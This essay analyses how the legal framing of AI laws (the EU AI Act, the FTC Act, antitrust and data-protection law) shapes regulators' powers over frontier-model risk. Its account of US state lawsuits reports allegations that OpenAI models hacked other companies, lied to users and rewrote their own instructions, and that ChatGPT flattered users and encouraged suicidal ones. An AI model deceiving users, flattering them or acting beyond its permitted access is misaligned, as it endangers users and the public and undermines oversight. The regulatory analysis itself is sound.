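# How the legal framing of AI regulation limits the enforcement tools regulators can use

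## Four kinds of law applied to AI and the tools they give

A mixture of new and old law governs artificial intelligence in the United States and the European Union. The main new statute is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act). Authorities also now apply older statutes on consumer protection, competition, data protection and discrimination to the companies that build or use AI. Each statute protects an interest, such as honest dealing with consumers or product safety, and that interest is its legal framing. The framing determines what counts as a violation, and therefore which powers an authority can use. An authority may be convinced that a model is dangerous but unable to stop it, because the legislature granted its powers for a different purpose.

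The problem is most severe for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from such a model: help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, or humans losing control of the system. The older consumer and competition statutes were written without these harms in mind, and the drafters of the AI Act considered them late and mostly in one part of the Act.

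### Where a regulator's powers come from

A US federal agency can do only what Congress has authorised by statute. For about four decades, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, used a clause that let it seek a "permanent injunction" to ask courts to make companies repay the people they had cheated. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday lender challenged a $1.27 billion repayment order. The lender's deception was no longer at issue, but the FTC lost the order because the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the clause did not cover repayment.

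Later rulings have further limited how far an agency can stretch an old statute to cover a new technology, and an agency that tries now runs a real risk of losing in court. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

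In the EU, treaties also limit the tools regulators can have, because the statute that provides those tools must itself be based on a treaty article. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the EU is not a sovereign state and has no inherent powers, so it may legislate only where the member states have given it the power by treaty. Some powers, such as trade, belong to the EU alone. It shares others with the member states, including consumer protection and the internal market (the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely). Internal security and crime prevention remain national.

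In a statute, the protected interest shapes what counts as a violation, which shapes the regulator's powers and, in turn, the remedies. Suppose a developer falsely advertises a chatbot as unable to help with weapons. Under a consumer-protection statute, the protected interest is the buyer's ability to choose based on true information, and the violation is the false claim. The regulator may investigate the claim and the evidence behind it. The most direct remedy is an order to stop making the claim, and the company could in principle comply by rewriting its website without changing the model. Under a product-safety statute, the protected interest is people's health and safety, the violation is releasing a product without adequate safeguards, and the remedy applies to the product itself.

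The tools that matter for this comparison are these:

- An authority can compel information. In the United States the usual instrument is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony that an agency issues before any lawsuit.
- It can examine something before it happens. Lawyers call this ex ante review; mergers and new medicines are the familiar cases.
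- It can order a company to halt, recall, change or delete a product. Interim measures do this temporarily, while an investigation or lawsuit continues.
- It can impose a fine, or ask a court to impose one.
- People other than the authority can go to court. A private right of action is a statute's permission for injured people or groups to sue, provided they have standing, the right to bring that particular claim.

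### The four framings

Consumer protection is the framing US authorities can most readily apply to AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which Congress passed in 1914 and widened in 1938, forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It covers almost every kind of business, so the FTC can bring a case over a chatbot without new legislation. But it would be hard to use Section 5 against a developer that had neither misled nor injured consumers, even if its research were dangerous.

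Competition law protects rivalry between firms. The leading US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade and the abuse of monopoly, and the Clayton Act of 1914 bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. In the European Union, Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbid cartels and the abuse of a dominant position. These laws give authorities strong tools, including review of large mergers before they close, and a merger authority can block one AI company from buying another. But it has no competition grounds to object to a hazardous model from a developer with many rivals, and might even consider the model good for competition.

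The AI Act is an example of product safety law. Kaminski and Selbst trace its core to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard scheme for products such as toys, elevators and medical devices. Under that scheme, a manufacturer checks its product against essential safety requirements, attaches the CE mark and can then sell it anywhere in the EU. National authorities monitor the market and can have a bad product corrected or withdrawn.

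The fourth framing is individual rights, and its leading statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It protects people whose personal data others collect and use. Kaminski and Selbst explain that a person whose rights a company has violated can complain to a data-protection authority, sue that authority, or sue the company. The AI Act lets people complain to the market authority and, for some decisions based on high-risk systems, gives them a right to an explanation, but it gives them no right to sue the provider. The GDPR supplies some version of every tool in the list above, but only where personal data are involved. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, a data-protection authority could not act on the pathogen, though it might be able to act on the model's training data. This framing also includes US anti-discrimination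 law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act let a job applicant or borrower sue over a discriminatory decision, whether a person or a model made it.

### The two halves of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act covers AI systems, which it sorts by use. Kaminski and Selbst compare this scheme to a traffic light. The Act bans a short list of practices. It permits a longer list of high-risk uses, in fields such as credit scoring, if the provider (usually the developer) manages risks, keeps documentation and completes a conformity assessment. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, and many providers carry it out themselves. The Act allows nearly all other uses, subject to some disclosure rules. Many of the high-risk duties do not yet apply because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to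 the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

This half rests on the assumption that one company develops a system, another uses it, and both know what it is for. ChatGPT did not fit that assumption. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and when generative AI became a public concern in 2022, legislators added a second half on general-purpose AI models. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the text in a public database of AI laws, defines these as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Providers of all such models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

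Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. There is no exemption for open-source models here. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

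training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Six times 400 billion parameters times 15 trillion tokens is 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The Commission can move the threshold, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, or its number of registered users. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher. Kaminski and Selbst cite a 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI that put about 20 models above the European threshold and one above the American. Training runs since then have made both figures too low.

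Computation is only a stand-in for capability, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists. "Systemic risk" is also broader than frontier risk. It includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, as well as the weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control scenarios in the Act's recitals (its statements of purpose).

The two halves also have different supervisors. National authorities oversee most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. The conformity assessment central to the rest of the Act does not apply to these models. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model itself, ask for remedial measures and, after a "structured dialogue" with the provider, make those measures binding. The July 2026 amendment expanded its enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation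 enters into force* (2026).

### Why an AI safety law rests on a market power

The EU has to regulate AI through a power such as Article 114 TFEU, which lets it align national laws to make the internal market work, because the treaties give it no general power to legislate for fundamental rights or for AI. The argument for using Article 114 is that without a common statute, 27 member states would write 27 different sets of AI rules, and a company could no longer sell the same system across the EU. Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes market rules on health, safety or consumers, which allows a law about trade to cover safety.

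The EU's power to pass internal market laws under Article 114 TFEU has limits. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states. Accordingly, the AI Act's opening article lists the functioning of the internal market and the uptake of AI first, alongside protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's only other legal basis is Article 16 TFEU, on data protection, which supports its restrictions on police use of biometric identification. The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is based on Article 114 alone.

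The EU AI Act rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so most of its obligations begin when a system or model is "placed on the market", meaning first supplied in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Most of the Act's obligations therefore do not apply to unreleased models.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs them. Recital 24 justifies this by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), doubts that the exclusion is lawful as it stands. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that a state can invoke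 national security to escape EU law only for purely governmental activity that involves no private company, but the Act's exclusion also covers private contractors. She also points out that a system used by both the police and the intelligence services has to comply, because it does not serve "exclusively" the excluded purposes.

The Act therefore covers a frontier model on sale to the public even if a defence ministry is among the customers, but not a system that a developer builds for the ministry alone. As a result, the EU has to regulate biological weapons and large cyberattacks as defects in something a company sells, even though they are security threats by any ordinary description.

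### Can one statute protect products and rights?

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of two classic traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental-rights protection. They argue that the combination can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between them. For example, the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which an engineer can estimate for an elevator, but it is much less clear how to estimate it for a loss of free speech. Kaminski and Selbst add that product-safety law accepts some harm, which is why it has recalls, while a case under EU rights law normally depends on whether a violation occurred, regardless of the measurable damage.

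Almada and Petit base their argument on three themes from the study of law and technology. One is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislators can write laws. The Act's history shows this. Its drafters had to add the part on general-purpose AI midway through the process, and two years after the Act entered into force, the EU was postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that providers needed were late.

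The regulatory lens, another of the themes, is the set of categories a law uses to define what it regulates. *The EU AI Act: a medley of product safety and fundamental rights?* (2022), the working paper that preceded the article, called the problem here a mismatch between means and ends. The AI Act treats AI as a product with an intended purpose. Kaminski and Selbst think it could as well have treated AI as a bureaucratic process for making decisions about people, which would have called for hearings and appeals. Frontier risk raises a different problem. The values of product-safety law fit well enough, since mass casualties from a pathogen are plainly a harm to health and safety, but its concept of a product fits poorly, because a frontier model has no single intended purpose and can do damage before anyone sells it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require an intended purpose,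 but they still depend on a sale.

Institutional path dependence is the tendency of agencies to enforce a new law according to their existing habits. Member states may assign enforcement of the Act to their existing product regulators, but several have chosen other bodies. Kaminski and Selbst report that a Finnish draft law made the transport and communications agency the national contact point, that an Italian bill chose the cybersecurity agency, and that other states picked their data-protection authorities. These three kinds of agency could easily interpret the same rule in three different ways when applying it to the same system.

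Mei and Sag (2025) go further in *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, arguing that rights in EU technology law, including the GDPR, function in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, largely agrees about the AI Act but sees a contrast with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a company whose data processing still looks highly risky after precautions must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which only some users of high-risk systems must carry out, and they file a summary.

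Defenders of the hybrid reply that the Act should be read together with other laws. *Addressing the Challenge of Protecting Fundamental Rights Through AI Regulation in the European Union* (Graef and Nemitz, 2024) presents it as one of several laws that the Commission designed to strengthen each other. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the product-safety approach, because the Act can concentrate on risk when other laws give people rights and remedies. This is a fair answer for someone whom an algorithm has refused a loan, but a weaker one for frontier risk, where very many people may be harmed and none of them has a claim until the harm has happened.

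Another reply, made in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), is that authorities must manage the uncertainty by learning comprehensively and fast while they apply the Act. The paper notes that methods for assessing risks to fundamental rights are immature compared with those for health and safety. Given the delays so far, it is doubtful that 27 sets of national authorities can learn this way. The AI Office has better odds because it is a single supervisor dealing with relatively few companies.

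Mei and Sag's argument also helps the defenders, probably more than they intended. If European rights law already works by weighing risks, the two traditions are closer than Almada and Petit suppose, and easier to combine. The 2026 amendment combines them on a small scale. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it justifies the ban by dignity and private life. The test for a provider whose system was not meant for this purpose comes from product safety law. The ban covers such a provider if the output was reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacked reasonable and adequate safeguards. The combination looks workable on paper, but the ban applies only from December 2, 2026, so it has not yet been tested in any cases.

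## What a regulator must prove before it can act

An authority can open an investigation on little more than a suspicion, but to win a case it must prove every element of a violation, and those elements differ between legal framings. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot and advertises it as safe, adding that its own tests found no dangerous help with biology. In fact, the model helps a hostile user with some training work on a pathogen, getting him past laboratory problems that would otherwise have stopped him. It also helps to consider cases where the developer never called the model safe, or where the people who fell ill had never used it.

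### Deception

US consumer-protection law has separate tests for deception and unfairness, and the FTC needs to satisfy only one. The deception test comes from a policy statement the agency issued in 1983. The FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

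This suits cases where a company advertises one number and its files contain another. Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, describes the agency's complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy, but its internal tests had found 53.2% on anything other than academic writing, about the same as a coin toss. The word "safe" is vaguer, and the developer's lawyers would call it puffery, a general boast on which no reasonable buyer relies. The FTC would therefore do better to challenge the specific statement that tests had found no dangerous help with biology.

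Materiality could be hard to prove. Mufarrige gives the example of a car buyer, who needs to know the full price but not how the engine works. He calls privacy a secondary characteristic of many products, so statements about it may be less likely to affect a purchase. A developer could borrow this reasoning and argue that almost nobody picks a chatbot because it refuses to discuss pathogens. The FTC could reasonably respond that its 1983 statement treats express claims, and claims about safety, as presumptively material. Business customers with their own insurers and regulators would also care about such refusals.

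If the developer made no safety claim, the FTC has to rely on what the developer implied or left out. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement recognizing that AI companies can deceive people by implying that their systems are suitable for particular uses. The FTC was concerned about companies that secretly tilt a model's answers for ideological ends, but the principle applies more broadly.

An older case, *International Harvester* (1984), is closer to the example. A tractor maker knew that hot gasoline could spray from the fuel tank when a farmer opened the cap, and for years it failed to give an adequate warning. The Commission accepted that selling a product implies that it is free of gross safety hazards. But the accidents were so rare that the Commission declined to call the company's silence deceptive, and found it unfair instead. It would probably treat a developer's silence about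 a small chance of catastrophe the same way. In practice few developers are silent, because the leading companies publish safety policies and test results, and any of these statements can turn out to be false.

In a deception case, the FTC has to show only that customers were likely to be misled, so it doesn't matter whether the victims had used the model. The outbreak is also almost irrelevant, because the elements of the case would be the same whether a thousand people died or none did.

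### Unfairness

The unfairness test addresses harm more directly. Congress wrote it into the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may declare a practice unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The agency may treat public policy as supporting evidence, but not as its main basis.

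Once people are ill, the injury is plainly substantial. Before that, the FTC has to show that the release is *likely* to cause injury, and frontier risks are often improbable in any given year. Suppose that releasing the model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an outbreak that kills 200,000 people:

expected deaths per year = 0.001 × 200,000 = 200

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. A car defect that killed 200 people a year would bring a recall, but a catastrophe with a 0.1% probability is not "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word, even if its expected death toll is the same. The FTC faced the question of low-probability harm in its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file of patient data on a file-sharing network. In 2016 the Commission ruled that a practice can meet the test when the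 possible harm is very large, even if its probability is low. A federal appeals court doubted this reading when it suspended the order later that year. In 2018 the court threw out the order for vagueness without settling what "likely" means, which may be the test's most important open question for frontier AI risk.

The condition that consumers could not avoid the injury is easier to meet when the victims never used the model. A user might have read a warning or chosen another chatbot, but someone who catches a disease on a train had no such choice. The developer could argue that these people are not "consumers", but *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is the best precedent against that argument. Neovi ran a website on which anyone could create a check, and fraudsters used it to draw money from other people's bank accounts. The appeals court held Neovi liable for an unfair practice, even though the account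 holders had never dealt with the company and criminals had chosen to misuse the site. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court refused to excuse a hotel group for poor data security merely because hackers had committed the theft.

Both cases had many real victims and a company that had ample warning. Neither court had to weigh the benefits of a useful general-purpose technology, which is more difficult. Hundreds of millions of people may use the model for homework, code and medical questions, and the FTC would have to weigh all of those benefits if the practice it attacks is "releasing the model". If the practice is "releasing the model without a filter on pathogen questions", the FTC has to weigh only the filter's drawbacks, mainly that it would wrongly refuse some questions from biologists. A competent lawyer for the agency would pick the narrow version. That version works best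 where a feasible safeguard exists, and less well where the dangerous help is spread through the model's general knowledge of biology and no filter would be reliable.

### What the FTC's reversal on Rytr means for misuse

The FTC has become more reluctant to hold AI companies responsible for what their customers do. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose uses included writing customer reviews. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive consumers, and of unfairly generating large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled by accepting an order. In December 2025 the Commission, under new leadership, reopened the case and set the order aside.

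Under the "means and instrumentalities" theory, a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. Mufarrige found that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr supplied deceptive marketing materials or an inherently deceptive or unfair product, or that it knew or had reason to know that any customer would use the service to break the law. Older cases had at least one of these elements. In a 1963 case, for example, a watch company had learned from complaints that licensees were using its trademark to mislead buyers. Mufarrige also found that the unfairness claim had too few facts to support a likelihood of injury and did not account for the benefits of AI. He considers condemning a service merely because someone could misuse it "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty".

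The means-and-instrumentalities theory would help little in the pathogen example anyway, because it covers suppliers who help others violate Section 5, and a terrorist is not engaged in unfair or deceptive commerce. The reversal matters more for the unfairness count. If the FTC now wants specific facts about likely injury, a general argument that capable models are dangerous will fail. The agency would need something like test results showing that people using the model completed laboratory tasks that a comparison group could not, and preferably evidence that the developer had seen those results.

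The best evidence that a model is dangerous, and that the company knew it, is usually in the developer's own safety evaluations. A developer that tests for biological misuse and releases the model anyway is therefore easier to sue than one that never tested. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces this difference, since a court could find that any frontier developer has reason to know about this risk by now, but the requirement still discourages testing.

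The reversal has limited binding force. The original order was a settlement, the Commission itself chose to drop it, and no court ruled on the order or the reversal, so a later Commission could return to the broader theory. States can already take a broader view, and several have.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) brings ten counts against the company's entities, nine of them also against its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four counts allege violations of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

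Most of the alleged acts involve harm to users and people near them. Florida accuses OpenAI of telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while it encouraged suicidal users, gave dangerous medical and drug advice, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also describes conversations between ChatGPT and a student before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. Florida further alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cutting months of safety testing to one week.

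Florida's deception test is close to the federal one. It covers a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Florida's unfairness test is looser than the federal one. The state's courts have called a practice unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is, for instance, unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers, which is close to the test the FTC used before 1980. The state pleads both that test and the modern three-part test.

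The complaint is inconsistent about who counts as a victim. In the factual section, Florida claims that neither consumers nor "innocent bystanders" could reasonably avoid the harm, but when it applies the three-part test, it mentions only "Florida consumers of ChatGPT". This difference could matter because the people shot at the university were not hurt as users of ChatGPT. It may also explain why Florida added common-law counts, which do not require anyone to have been a consumer.

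In its complaint, Florida uses frontier risk mainly as evidence that Altman knew the product was dangerous. It quotes his 2023 remark that he worried about an AI "that could design novel biological pathogens" and cites his warnings about human extinction. No count depends on a biological threat or a loss of control. According to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI did not immediately answer a request for comment.

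On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under state consumer-protection statutes. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, and that it failed to disclose known risks. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

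These states' claims focus more on frontier risk than Florida's did. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports accusations that OpenAI's models hacked into other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions. The states argue that such harms to the broader public were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking its testing was adequate. Idaho described "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

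A court probably could not use a consumer-protection statute to limit research because a company made a misleading statement about testing. A judge could order OpenAI to stop overstating its tests. A limit on self-improving models would need an unfairness theory broad enough to cover dangers from models that no consumer has bought, and the states' strongest evidence is about teenagers and a chatbot. The states' demand for such a limit could still be useful in negotiation. In August 2026 Meta settled claims from nearly every state over teenage social media addiction for $18 billion, and accepted safety measures that a court might never have ordered.

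OpenAI's public answer deals mainly with children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", while conceding that no system can be perfect. OpenAI says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune reports that OpenAI was also reviewing the rogue models, which it calls misaligned, and had found nothing close to the July incident in which one of its agents hacked into another AI company.

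California sued over that incident in November 2026, and its case fits the pathogen example best. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering its users and the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. One legal theory is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. California argues that OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments misled its customers and the public. The other theory is public nuisance, which requires an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety.

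A nuisance claim requires neither a false statement nor a customer, so it would still be available in both variations of the pathogen example. But courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. A developer that promoted its model after its own tests had shown the danger looks much like the paint companies. However, judges are reluctant to stop a nuisance that has not happened yet unless the harm is close to certain, which is again a problem when the regulator can show only a small probability of harm.

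### Product safety

Product-safety law assesses the product itself, so the developer's advertising hardly matters. Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, a product presents a risk if it could harm interests such as people's health and safety to a degree that is not reasonable and acceptable. The authority judges this under normal or reasonably foreseeable use, which includes foreseeable misuse. The definition covers harm to anyone, including people who never bought the product. The pathogen example meets nearly all of this definition.

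An EU authority can also act when a provider fails to meet a set requirement. For a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the AI Office could show that the provider did not properly test the model, or did not reduce a risk it had found, without showing that anyone had been harmed. The AI Office can also ask for risk-reducing measures when its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, a standard far easier to meet than proving that injury is likely.

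A regulator would have most difficulty showing that a provider's precautions were inadequate. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no figure for how much help with a pathogen is too much. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which the Commission helped to produce, has providers define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk. A developer that chose a lenient level and stayed within it would have a reasonable defence. A small specialised model below the threshold might give the same help, yet its provider would owe none of these duties unless the model qualified as general-purpose and the Commission designated it as a systemic risk.

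The United States has no comparable regulator for AI models, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with physical goods. It relies instead on product-liability law, which courts apply after an injury. Florida uses this law to bring claims of defective design and failure to warn. The state argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that a reasonable alternative design was available. In the pathogen example, the alternative could be a filter or a training set without the most hazardous papers. A seller cannot defend against a design claim by showing that it said nothing about the product, and since 1976 Florida's strict liability has also protected foreseeable bystanders.

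Whether a chatbot is a "product" is still disputed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of AI companions, to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. A recipe for a pathogen looks more like an idea, so plaintiffs suing over a terrorist's use of one would probably have to base their claim on missing safeguards, and then convince a jury that the terrorist's crime did not break the chain of causation. That argument depends mostly on whether the crime was foreseeable, and the developer's published warnings about biological misuse would help the plaintiffs show that it was.

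### Individual rights

A data-protection authority must show that a company processed personal data and broke a rule in doing so, for example by having no lawful basis, collecting more than it needed or failing to keep the data secure. In the pathogen example, the case could concern only the training data, which may well include the names and writings of thousands of scientists. If the developer used them unlawfully, it committed a violation, but removing them would not remove the hazardous knowledge.

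Discrimination law fits even less well, because someone who catches a disease has no employment decision to challenge under a statute like Title VII. Under Title VII, a job applicant can prove that an employer treated her worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. She can also prove that a neutral practice, such as screening by a model, disproportionately affects a protected group, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary.

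Only a different kind of harm would help the regulator here. If the attacker had used the model to extract people's medical records, the data-protection authority would have a case about the danger itself. The false safety claim and the identity of the victims make little difference.

### Competition law and agreements to slow down

A competition authority has to show harm to competition. Under the Sherman Act, an agreement is unlawful only if it restrains trade unreasonably, and a monopolist breaks the law only if it gained or kept its power by excluding rivals. In the EU, an agreement can be unlawful because its object is to restrict competition, without proof of its effects, but the Commission can block a merger only if it would significantly impede effective competition.

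The developer in the example acted alone, bought no other company and excluded no competitor. Its false claim may have drawn customers away from more careful rivals, but US courts rarely treat false advertising as monopolisation. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to consider a breach of data-protection law when deciding whether a dominant firm had abused its position. An authority might apply the same reasoning to a breach of the AI Act, though it would still have to prove dominance.

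Competition law may matter more for what it forbids. Suppose the three largest developers find that their next models all give this kind of help, and none wants to stop while the others continue. They agree to train nothing larger for six months. This is close to ideal for safety, but it is also an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce. US courts condemn the plainest such agreements, such as price-fixing and simple limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

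Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unreasonable. Congress could make an exception for an industry if it thought competition there was bad for safety. A lower chance of a pandemic benefits everyone, but it probably doesn't count as a benefit to competition.

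Companies can break antitrust law without discussing prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and a settlement barred the practice. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers were making their products dirtier than they could have been, so their motives were the opposite of those behind a safety pause. But in both cases, the authorities treated a joint limit on technical development as an antitrust matter.

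Less ambitious cooperation carries less antitrust risk. If the three developers agreed only on a common test for help with pathogens, each could still train and sell what it liked. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can be good for competition if the process keeps commercially interested members from rigging them. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department saw little antitrust problem with sharing information about cyber threats, and a warning about a dangerous capability is similar. In the EU, Article 101(3) TFEU can exempt a restrictive agreement that produces benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than is indispensable and does not eliminate competition. A short pause with a published end date might qualify, but an indefinite one probably would not.

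Recent official statements in Washington do not encourage AI developers to pause. In its April testimony to the Senate, *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC described itself as a "cop on the beat" for markets that does not choose which laws to enforce. Mufarrige called the promotion of American AI innovation a top priority. Neither was discussing a pause, but developers' lawyers would read such statements before approving one.

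Supporters of an exemption argue that the legal risk falls on the companies that want to be careful. A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, and one that proposes that they all stop risks treble damages and possibly criminal charges. Florida describes an early attempt to avoid this race. Before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded its rival Anthropic, asked for a commitment that OpenAI would help any project that achieved artificial general intelligence, even a competitor's. By Florida's account, the provision disappeared just before the deal closed.

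Opponents reply that incumbents have always found public-spirited reasons to restrict output. A six-month limit on training would also protect the three largest developers from one another, and extending it to smaller firms would keep them small. Antitrust officials are also badly placed to judge whether a claimed biological danger is real. These objections are convincing against a general exemption for anything that companies label as safety, but weaker against a narrow exemption in which the government sees the test results and can approve or end the agreement. US law already has a model for this in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised for national-defence purposes. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19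 pandemic.

Companies can also ask for legislation together, because US antitrust law protects such petitions even when the resulting law would reduce competition. OpenAI's call for industry-wide rules is therefore lawful, whatever its motives. The kind of court order that some of the eight states want would not involve an agreement among rivals either. It would bind only OpenAI, so other developers could continue training.

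## What regulators can demand to see

The company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it, including test results, incident logs, internal messages and the model itself. A regulator has to obtain that evidence before it can prove deception, unfair injury or a missing safeguard. Legislators have generally given agencies more power to demand information than to act on it, and for frontier risk the difference is especially large at the FTC.

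### How the FTC gets documents and testimony

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, which it sends under Section 20 of the FTC Act. The Commission first adopts a resolution describing the subject of the investigation, and a commissioner then signs each demand. In November 2023 it adopted a ten-year resolution for products and services that use AI, so staff don't need a new resolution for every AI company they want to question. Each demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law that conduct may break.

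A company that objects to a demand must first talk to FTC staff. It can then petition the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, within 20 days of receiving it or by the date the answers are due, whichever is sooner. Companies rarely find this attractive because the petition is public and goes to the body that issued the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company faces no penalty for refusing until the court orders it to comply, after which it risks contempt.

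Courts seldom side with a company that challenges an agency's demand for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion, or even just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, and the demand must be reasonably definite and relevant. But in August 2025 a federal judge blocked a demand to Media Matters, an advocacy group, because the FTC had probably sent it in retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company that has quarrelled with the administration could make the same argument, but it would be less likely to win if it had also had real security incidents.

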